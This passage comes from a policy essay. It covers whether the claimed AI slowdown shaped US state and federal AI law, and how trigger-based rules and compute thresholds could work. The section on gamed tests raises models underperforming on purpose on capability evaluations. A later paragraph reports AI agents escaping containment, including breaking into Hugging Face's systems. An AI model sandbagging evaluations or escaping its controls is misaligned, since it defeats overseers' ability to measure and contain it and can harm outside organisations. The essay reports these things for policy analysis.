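Sheehan thought that money, talent and computing power mattered far more than regulation, and he did not claim that these rules helped China catch up. China might have advanced faster without them, but its progress shows that a country can impose much heavier duties than SB 53 does and still compete.

### What the argument costs its supporters

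The advisers' position is consistent if the race is for market share or military advantage. It is less consistent when they say that a few months could decide the race. Sacks argued in August 2025 that leads in AI were temporary because companies kept overtaking one another. If so, a Chinese lead might be temporary too. He could answer that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American competitor's because of who would control the technology. That is a good reason to want to stay ahead, but it does not show that a Chinese lead would be permanent.

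Other politicians spoke as if the race would have a permanent winner. Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, said that the winning nation's values would "dominate AI". *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Such claims make most sense if AI will soon be powerful enough to give one country a lasting advantage. But anyone who expects AI that powerful soon also has to take the warnings about it seriously, and can't use the slowdown argument to dismiss them.

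If the race is for market share, opponents of regulation can still make the slowdown argument, but the race is much less urgent. They then have to show that the benefits of a particular rule don't justify the customers American companies would lose because of it. They may be able to show this for licensing or for fifty conflicting state laws, but it is much harder to show for a requirement to publish a safety plan.

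America's lead is also a reason to test its models. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that the risks in American frontier models were probably "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have, and it wanted government experts to evaluate them. If Sacks's June 2026 estimate was right, finding a dangerous ability in a new American model could give hospitals and power companies six to nine months to prepare before a Chinese model had the same ability.

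## How would rules that follow trends work?

A conditional rule imposes duties on AI companies only after a stated event, such as a model reaching a certain level of ability. People who disagree about the future of AI can agree on such a rule in advance. If a rule takes effect only when AI can automate AI research, someone who shares Sacks's doubts should expect it to impose no duties for years, while someone who fears a takeoff gets a law that is ready when the takeoff starts. The two sides can still argue over who decides that the event has happened.

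AI companies first used the idea in promises about their own conduct. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, described these promises in a 2024 paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help, and would delay the model if the safeguards were not ready. But a company can rewrite its own promise and its competitors need not make one, whereas a law would bind all of them.

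### Five decisions

Legislators who want a conditional rule have to make five decisions. A hypothetical rule based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, illustrates each one.

1. **Choose an indicator.** The rule uses the time horizon because METR has measured it for many models in the same way.
2. **Set a trigger.** The duty begins when a model reaches eight hours, about one working day.
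3. **Name the duty.** The model's developer must let outside experts test whether it can do AI research, and must report how the company uses it internally.
4. **Say who measures.** A government testing body runs the tests or approves someone independent to do so.
5. **Provide for revision.** The testing body reviews the indicator and the trigger every year and can replace them if they stop working.

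The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, has published a sample clause for a hypothetical law against exporting AI models with certain risky abilities. The clause uses a different kind of trigger, based on the cost of obeying the law rather than the danger. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could tell which models the law covered. The system would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models outside the law, miss no more than 1% of those inside it, and cost at most $10,000 per check. LawAI reasons that AI able to do this work cheaply must already be advanced, and that weaker AI probably poses less risk.

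That reasoning fails for a specialised model that is dangerous in biology and bad at everything else. LawAI also admitted that the clause does not require the Secretary to make a finding, so an administration that disliked the law could keep it from taking effect. Legislators could fix this by setting a deadline, after which the law takes effect unless the Secretary explains why it should not.

Even a 1% error rate may be too high. If the law covers one model in 1,000 and companies check 100,000 models, the system would correctly flag 99 of the 100 covered models and wrongly flag 999 others. Only about one flagged model in 11 would fall under the law. The clause requires a summary that a person can review, but someone would have to review more than a thousand summaries.

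### Working back from the trigger

Eight hours is 3.5 times GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or about 1.8 doublings. A model will reach the trigger in about 13 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or in about seven months if it doubles every four.

Suppose a government needs a year to write the rule, hire testers and agree on methods. If it had started on the day GPT-5 came out, it would have finished about three weeks early under the slower trend and almost five months late under the faster one.

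By the same arithmetic, a government that needs L months to prepare should start when the best model's time horizon reaches T ÷ 2^(L/d), where T is the trigger and d is the doubling time in months. For an eight-hour trigger and a year of work, that is 2 hours 26 minutes on the slower trend and one hour on the faster one. OpenAI's o3 had already passed one hour in April 2025. A government that expects fast progress therefore has to start while models still look fairly unimpressive.

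The legal wording can matter as much as the trend. METR's estimate for GPT-5 had a wide margin of error and was much lower for an 80% success rate. The table shows how long a model would take to reach eight hours under different versions of the rule, assuming each figure grows at the same rate.

| Figure the rule uses | GPT-5's result | Wait if it doubles every 7 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
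|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success, central estimate | 25 minutes | 30 months | 17 months |
| 50% success, low end of the range | 1 hour | 21 months | 12 months |
| 50% success, central estimate | 2 hours 17 minutes | 13 months | 7 months |
| 50% success, high end of the range | 4.5 hours | 6 months | 3 months |

A rule triggered by "a time horizon of eight hours", with no further detail, could therefore take effect in three months or in two and a half years. A cautious legislator would use the high end of the range for a light duty, such as reporting, and the low end for a burdensome one, such as delaying a release.

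The faster trend proved more accurate. Among 2025's models, the time horizon doubled every three and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes in December 2025, so at that rate the best model would have reached eight hours by about March 2026. By June, METR had measured a model with a time horizon well above eight hours. A government that began work in response to GPT-5 and took a year would have been several months late.

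### Radical optionality

One response to this problem is to do the slow preparation now and leave strict rules until later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two LawAI researchers, calls for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building up information, expertise and legal powers. Winter and Bullock think this preparation will take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting will have to act unprepared.

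Under their plan, companies would first publish what they safely could and report sensitive details privately to a federal agency. Employees who reported a serious danger would have legal protection, even if their employer had broken no law. Auditors would then check whether companies' safety plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Governments would also test models themselves and set up secure ways to share the results.

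Much of this would place little burden on companies. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, although some asked for changes. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

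Winter and Bullock want few detailed rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with people copying music at home, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Rules are also hard to remove once an industry and its regulators have organised themselves around them. On this point they agree with Sacks. However, they note that people who want to leave AI entirely to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that it will never become very powerful, since hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market.

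Their strategy requires a real possibility that AI will, within ten years, change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but it does not require a fast takeoff. They concede that if progress stops, most of the preparation will have been unnecessary. The loss would mainly be public money, which makes the strategy easier to defend than a halt to AI development.

They go too far when they argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on it. They claim that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the other 5% would justify its cost "a thousand times over". For that to be true, the measure would have to be worth 20,000 times its cost when it worked. A $1 billion agency would have to produce $20 trillion in benefits, which is possible if it prevents a catastrophe but not if it only slightly improves the government's response. Most of the measures they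 propose are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

An opponent can also object that an agency with staff and legal powers will look for reasons to use them. Sacks made a similar objection when he called disclosure a "stepping stone" to government approval. Legislators can reduce this risk by specifying what evidence would justify each new power and making the powers expire unless Congress renews them.

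How prepared a government is also depends on which options it gives up. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act to be the best federal plan for frontier AI safety proposed by July 2026, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. If the federal rules proved too weak, states could not strengthen them.

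### Who the state laws cover

The thresholds in California's and New York's laws determine which companies have duties, not when the duties begin. But they raise the same problem, because legislators have to choose a number that may soon be out of date.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting both the original run and later training. The law's main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

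SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year from 2027 "whether and how to update" these definitions, so that they still describe companies at the frontier. The legislature has to pass any changes, which is slower than letting an agency change the number but keeps elected politicians in control.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the same 10^26 figure but added a cost test. It covered models "the compute cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars" and developers that had spent more than that in total on training such models. It also covered cheaper models that a developer had distilled from a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Without that clause, a company could have trained a large model in private and released a smaller copy that the law didn't cover.

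The final version of the RAISE Act, which the governor negotiated with the legislature, replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year, which gives legislators a chance to reconsider the thresholds.

The revenue test protects small businesses, but it can miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) suggested regulating companies according to their annual spending on AI research or computing power, which would catch such a laboratory. It mainly argued that the law should focus on the company rather than on each model. The European Union's AI Act regulates models, and Winter and Bullock point out that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Regulating the company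 instead might help with this.

A fixed threshold can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, whose underlying model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered R1, even though it was close to the best model in the world. California would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would instead let an agency, supervised by elected politicians, define a frontier model.

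### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 a draft federal bill drew the opposite complaint, that a threshold was too low. Anthropic wrote the draft and gave it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The next day Sacks asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" FLOPs are the computing operations used in training. He said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

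Sacks repeated the criticism on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his view that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used by the leading models. He thought the cost of complying would favor the largest companies over smaller ones.

He was right that 10^25 operations was no longer the frontier. It was close in 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that amount. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^27 costs $1.4 billion. A well-funded startup can afford the smaller run but not the larger one, and the price of computing keeps falling.

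"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most startups build products on other companies' models and never train one that large. The phrase would be closer to the truth if a startup that modified a large open-weight model had to count the computation used to train the original. A law should say whether that computation counts.

A model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. One that can help a criminal attack a hospital can still do so after a better model comes out. Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a training run of 10^25 operations in 2026 produces a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 2023. Models just above a fixed computation threshold therefore become more capable every year, even as they fall further behind the frontier.

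A threshold that moves with the frontier would solve Sacks's problem but create another. If a law covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one, the threshold today would be about 10^26. If the largest training runs then grew fourfold each year, the threshold would pass 10^27 in less than two years, and new models trained with as much computation as today's best would no longer be covered. Exempting them would make sense if defences had improved enough by then, but not if hospitals still hadn't repaired their systems.

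LawAI recommends using computation only as a first filter, alongside other tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do. Under this approach, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations might have to run a few safety tests and would face further duties only if the results were worrying. A revenue or spending test could exempt small companies from the remaining requirements. The European Union's AI Act uses a version of this approach. It presumes that a model above that threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

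Anthropic had worried about the opposite error a year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53. It called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable start but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but burdens more harmless companies, so the right number depends on how much work the law requires. A threshold that is too low for a law requiring government approval before release may be reasonable for one requiring an annual report.

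Safety advocates disliked the draft for another reason. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for safe models or their evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

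*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Hashim reported that Cimino also promised to revise the language that overrode state laws.

An agency with the power to adjust the threshold could respond to both complaints by raising it if the law covered harmless startups and lowering it if small models became dangerous. Sacks distrusts officials with this kind of discretion, but Congress could limit changes to a stated range and require officials to publish their reasons. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main frontier AI bills in Congress at the start of December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

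### Gamed tests and late evidence

Once a test result has legal consequences, companies have a reason to manipulate it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected an official test. An AI developer could similarly stop training just below a threshold, or train a model to do badly on tasks where a high score would trigger a legal duty. A model might also underperform without anyone telling it to.

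Test results are harder to manipulate when the testers do not depend on the developer for work. Anthropic's draft would have let evaluators certify themselves, and Bullock warned that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits", Hashim reported. Rules can also use several indicators, since a company will find it harder to manipulate a public benchmark, a private test and its own incident record all at once. Employees can also report manipulation. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock note that its special protections cover only staff who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who noticed a rigged test might not qualify.

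Even honest measurements can stop working. By 2026 METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could have said with confidence whether a model had reached a 32-hour trigger. A rule can deal with this by starting the duty when testers can no longer rule out that a model has passed the trigger. Anthropic followed this principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

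The most serious objection for people who fear a fast takeoff is that the evidence may come too late. If AI goes from helping researchers to replacing them within a few months, a law that gives companies a year to comply will be useless. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that some people in AI safety had given up on legislation for this reason by November 2026, and that they had done so too soon.

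Legislators can allow for this by using several triggers. Reporting could begin immediately. Outside testing could begin when a model reached a time horizon of eight hours, and limits on a company's internal use of a model could begin when AI was doing most of the company's research. Each stage would give the government information and time to prepare for the next. The early stages would have to cost little, because they would begin before anyone knew whether the later ones were necessary.

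The government also needs enough testers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported Sacks's warning in August 2026 that approval rules would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing". Conditional rules could lengthen these queues, because companies with similar models would reach the same trigger within a few months of each other. If each test takes six weeks and the government can run only one at a time, the last of five companies could wait almost seven months for its result. That is longer than the time horizon took to double in 2025, so the government would be testing an outdated model.

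Some duties should apply before any trigger is met. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped the controls meant to contain them. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI responded that voluntary reports had proved insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more information about how companies use AI internally. A trigger based on released models would miss a dangerous unreleased model unless its developer already had to report it.

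## Did the slowdown argument change state or federal law in 2025?

The slowdown argument probably had little effect on state or federal AI policy in 2025. California and New York both made incident reporting mandatory within five months of GPT-5's release, while the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI at all.

An argument changed a law only if people were making it before the decision, someone with power over the decision used it or gave way to it, and the outcome would have been unlikely without it. The last condition is the easiest to overlook. If a president is already 90% likely to sign an order, a new argument can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points.

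Arguments about the cost of rules, conflicts between state laws or competition with China don't count as the slowdown argument, even when the same people make them, because they apply whether or not AI progress is slowing down. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so the slowdown argument's absence from public documents is only moderate evidence that it had no influence. Its absence from a lobbyist's letter is stronger evidence than its absence from a law, because a lobbyist who expects an argument to work has good reason to include it.

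| Decision in 2025 | After GPT-5? | Did decision-makers use the slowdown argument? | Likely without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws, July | No | Too early for GPT-5 to play a part | Yes |
| California legislators narrow SB 53, by early September | Yes | They cited opponents' concerns, which were about other things | Probably |
| Newsom signs SB 53, September | Yes | No, he described AI as evolving rapidly | Yes |
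| Republican leaders drop preemption from the defence bill, December | Yes | Sacks used it that autumn, but preemption failed | Yes |
| Trump signs an order against state AI laws, December | Yes | Two advisers involved had made it in public | Probably |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act with changes, December | Yes | Not established | Probably |

### The moratorium, before GPT-5

The fight over the ten-year moratorium shows what each side wanted before anyone could cite GPT-5. Because the moratorium was part of a budget bill, its supporters in the Senate had to get it past the Byrd rule, which lets senators remove provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June that the Senate Commerce Committee had therefore tied it to federal money for broadband, so states that wanted the money would have to comply with the moratorium. Gabriel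 Weil, a law professor, called the new funding a "fig leaf" for a policy that had nothing to do with the budget.

The committee's first version put this condition on $500 million of new funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said later wording put $42 billion at risk. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists among the opponents 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

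Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, nearly saved the moratorium. She agreed with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. She backed out the night before the vote, saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", Government Technology reported. Under the moratorium, Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on deepfakes and AI in education, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium.

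Republicans who opposed the moratorium talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. AI could already cause most of these problems, so a forecast of slower progress would not have answered the objections. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, did bring up future AI, saying she was "not voting for the development of Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The slowdown argument might have reassured her about Skynet, but she also objected that the moratorium would destroy federalism.

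Bloomberg Government reported that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Sacks and Kratsios supported it from the White House. At least five weeks before GPT-5 came out, all of them already wanted to stop state regulation.

### What people expected in August

A week after the GPT-5 launch, Transformer warned that policymakers would "no doubt pick up on" the story of an AI slowdown, and that preparing for very powerful AI would seem less urgent. It based this on Altman's 2023 statement to Congress that releasing better models step by step gives people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer thought GPT-4 and its successors had made politicians take AGI more seriously, so a model that seemed disappointing could undo some of that effect and give people like Sacks "a false sense of security".

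Mowshowitz also feared that Washington was drawing the wrong lesson, but did not think GPT-5 explained the administration's existing policy. Officials had been promoting chip sales and market share for months, and in Mowshowitz's view the botched launch was just their latest talking point. If Transformer was right, some politicians who had supported frontier rules should have lost interest that autumn, whereas on Mowshowitz's account the administration should have kept asking for what it had wanted in June, with one more argument for it.

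Dean Ball wrote much of the AI Action Plan before leaving the White House that month. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he said that a good number of people in the administration were convinced AI would transform the world, while others thought it would "peter out". He was talking about people he had worked with, so some officials probably expected a slowdown before GPT-5 seemed to confirm it.

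Ball, for example, favoured preemption without believing in a slowdown. He called the pessimism about GPT-5 "kind of nuts" and expected AI that would be extremely useful, though unlike a human mind, between 2027 and 2030. He wanted one set of national rules for developing AI, because "we can't have 50 rules", but would have left states free to restrict how people used it.

Transformer quoted Ball as saying that preemption should not look like a moratorium. He also said that a company should not get preemption and a shield from lawsuits just for publishing a model's technical specifications or what it had done to reduce biological risks. He called such a deal "complete insanity" and said that "no American will find that to be just".

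By this standard, Congress could not offer companies both benefits in return for a national version of SB 53's disclosure rules. Ball did not specify what would be enough, but the answer should depend partly on how powerful AI will become. If progress is about to stop, the public loses less by giving up state laws, and Congress could reasonably accept weaker federal rules in exchange. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030, as Ball did, should ask for stronger federal rules.

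### California's SB 53

If the slowdown argument weakened any law in 2025, SB 53 is the likeliest candidate, because California legislators narrowed the bill at about the right time. They finished a large set of amendments on 5 September, four weeks after GPT-5's release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made since its July analysis:

- The bill no longer required outside audits from 2030.
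- Its main duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, up from $100 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which companies the bill covered.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Companies could keep their risk assessments of models used internally out of public view, and send the state confidential summaries instead.

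These were substantial concessions. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a violation fell from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%.

The committee wrote that legislators had made the changes "to address opposition concerns", and its analysis includes some of the opponents' letters. In a joint letter about the amended bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups worried about trade secrets, special whistleblower rules for one industry and a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They also wanted more flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, a complaint they had first made on 12 July, before GPT-5 was released. They did not argue that AI progress had slowed.

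The groups complained that the bill covered too few developers. They wrote that small companies could also build dangerous models, as DeepSeek had shown, and that the bill did too little about "the very real risks" these posed. The groups may have had tactical reasons to say this, since a bill that covers more companies draws more opposition, but it is nearly the opposite of saying that the danger has receded. Legislators instead narrowed the bill's coverage by raising the revenue threshold.

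The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, came closer to the slowdown argument. In a letter reprinted in the state Senate's floor analysis of 12 September, it objected that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk included scenarios that "may not reflect real-world AI capabilities or threats". This objection was about what AI could do at the time, not how quickly it was improving, and in the same letter the group called AI "a rapidly evolving field". The group also criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was no longer in the bill, so it may have written the letter before GPT-5 came out.

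OpenAI also lobbied Newsom in August. According to Transformer, the company suggested that California should treat it as complying with state law because it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, among other agreements. OpenAI's own product had started the talk of a slowdown, but its argument here was about duplication. The final bill partly addressed that kind of complaint by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, though not European ones.

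Supporters of SB 53 still argued that AI was advancing quickly. Anthropic told legislators that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". In its analysis, the Assembly committee called progress on AI agents "rapid", but it also described o3 as recently released, so parts of the text were probably written before August. Other supporters did not rely on the pace of progress. A coalition of advocacy groups told Newsom that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged and should not repeat the mistake, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*.

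The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May but approved the final version by only 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The drop is not clear evidence that support was cooling, because the bill had changed between the votes. In May it was mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing centre, and the duties that industry disliked most were added later.

Newsom then had to decide whether to sign. He was probably the politician most open to evidence of a slowdown, because he had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. If he had thought GPT-5 showed that AI was levelling off, he could have cited that request to justify a second veto.

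Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he gave as his reasons the report he had commissioned from experts, the need to balance innovation with safety, and the absence of national standards. He said in the press release that the technology "rapidly evolves" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The leaders of the expert group added that "more frontier breakthroughs will occur".

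There is no evidence that the slowdown argument affected Newsom's decision, and little that it affected the amendments. Legislators had a simpler reason to make concessions, because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53 also needed his signature. The mood after GPT-5 may still have made opponents bolder or supporters readier to settle. But before GPT-5 came out, SB 53 was already much lighter than SB 1047, and industry was asking for further cuts.

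### The defence bill

In November, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill. *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard*, a podcast episode with Ball as a guest, presented the attempt as a repeat of the summer's fight, except that supporters were now promising some federal safeguards on AI safety and child protection, where the moratorium had offered none.

Past cases may explain why they changed their approach. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that when Congress overrides state laws, it usually puts a federal rule in their place. It is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single national one. In the 1960s, for example, car makers opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes, but they asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their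 own limits. Food companies similarly wanted help from Congress after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food and other states looked ready to follow.

By the autumn of 2025, AI companies had an incentive to seek federal preemption of state laws, because California had enacted one frontier AI law and New York's governor had yet to decide on another. That incentive explains their interest in preemption better than the claim that GPT-5 showed a slowdown. The car and food industries had the same incentive, and nobody had to claim that their technology had stopped advancing.

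Fu and Phillips-Robins also described the debate over preemption in early September, a month after GPT-5's release. Supporters of preemption warned that a tangle of state rules would harm innovation. Opponents replied that AI was developing so rapidly that letting states experiment was more valuable than uniform rules. In this account, the side that cited the pace of AI progress was defending state regulation and thought progress was fast.

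Sacks used the slowdown argument in his November interview with Andreessen Horowitz, but preemption failed again. By mid-December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had confirmed that preemption was no longer in the defence bill, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. If the slowdown argument had persuaded many members of Congress, Republicans who had worried about Skynet in June should have been easier to win over. The failure is only weak evidence that the argument did not persuade them, because concerns about children and states' rights were enough to defeat the proposal either way.

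Congress also passed no law on frontier AI safety in 2025. It had not passed one before GPT-5 either, so its inaction may not reflect the loss of urgency that Transformer had predicted.

### The December executive order

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order in December. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. According to the Center for AI Safety, the attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to identify states with objectionable laws and declare them ineligible for federal broadband funding. Losing broadband funding had also been the main threat in the Senate's moratorium, which senators had voted down five months earlier.

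The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure rule for AI developers, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain how laws against deceptive business practices apply to AI. White House advisers Kratsios and Sacks were to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules but leave some in place, including those on child safety. That exception addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. A speaker quoted by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) later described the proposal as having "very little in the way of federal policy".

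The order was more closely connected to people who made the slowdown argument than any other decision in 2025. Krishnan, who had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI after GPT-5's release, was "instrumental in crafting" it, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. He or Sacks probably mentioned the supposed slowdown to colleagues while the administration was working on the order.

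But they would probably have wanted the order anyway. Sacks had supported the moratorium before GPT-5, and Trump had called for preemption in July. If GPT-5 had been a great success, the advisers could have cited it as proof of what American companies achieve when governments leave them alone. The Center for AI Safety described the order's aims as ending the differences among state rules and limiting states' power over commerce beyond their borders, and neither aim depends on how fast AI is improving. The Center's summary doesn't show what officials told one another in private, but the administration asked in December for much the same thing as in June, as Mowshowitz's account implied it would.

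### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act two months before GPT-5 was released, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not receive it until December. This gave her four months after the release to hear the argument that AI progress had stalled. The Center for AI Safety thought she might veto the act because she had proposed changes that would have weakened it and the state Senate had rejected them.

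Hochul signed the New York act after the legislature agreed to changes, including the same revenue test as California's. That change more likely came from copying California than from a loss of interest in AI risk. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and companies that could not get a single national law had good reason to want the two state laws to match. The original act was also much harsher than SB 53, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and up to $30 million for later ones, so Hochul could soften it and still sign a serious law.

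The industry was already working against New York's RAISE Act before GPT-5 was released. In June, the Software and Information Industry Association urged legislators to withdraw it, according to Transformer. By December, the industry's political committee, Leading the Future, had released its first advertisements, including one attacking Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state Assembly. The Center for AI Safety blamed the industry's campaign for governors vetoing ambitious state bills that year or legislators passing weakened versions. Lobbying and the threat of well-funded opponents are a more likely cause of the concessions in New York than the slowdown argument, although Hochul may have had several reasons for them.

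Hochul signed the act after Trump had ordered the federal government to challenge state laws like it. A governor who believed that frontier AI had stalled could have defended a veto more easily than a new law.

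## Did opponents of regulation change their case when progress was fast in 2026?

The case against frontier regulation should have weakened in 2026 if it depended on slow progress. The Trump administration did become willing to control particular models that year, but it still rejected binding rules, and the advisers who had made the slowdown argument mostly gave other reasons for opposing them.

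### Mythos reaches the White House

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in early April, it wrote that the fallout from a public release "could be severe", according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It therefore limited access to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of leading financial executives to discuss the model.

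Within weeks the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. It feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that no law gave officials this power and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The government did not scrutinise OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, although tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute found it almost as capable as Anthropic's model.

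In early May the Trump administration began discussing a formal review of new models before release. On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* treated the new discussions as a reversal, though its writer disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) reported that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said companies should release models once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA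 drug" (the FDA is the agency that approves medicines).

Officials were worried about hackers using Mythos rather than about runaway AI progress. Its hacking ability alone made it dangerous, so it could alarm people who had never believed that superintelligence was imminent.

### The order Trump did not sign

Officials had drafted an executive order that would let companies voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump postponed the signing on the morning of 21 May, when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for it.

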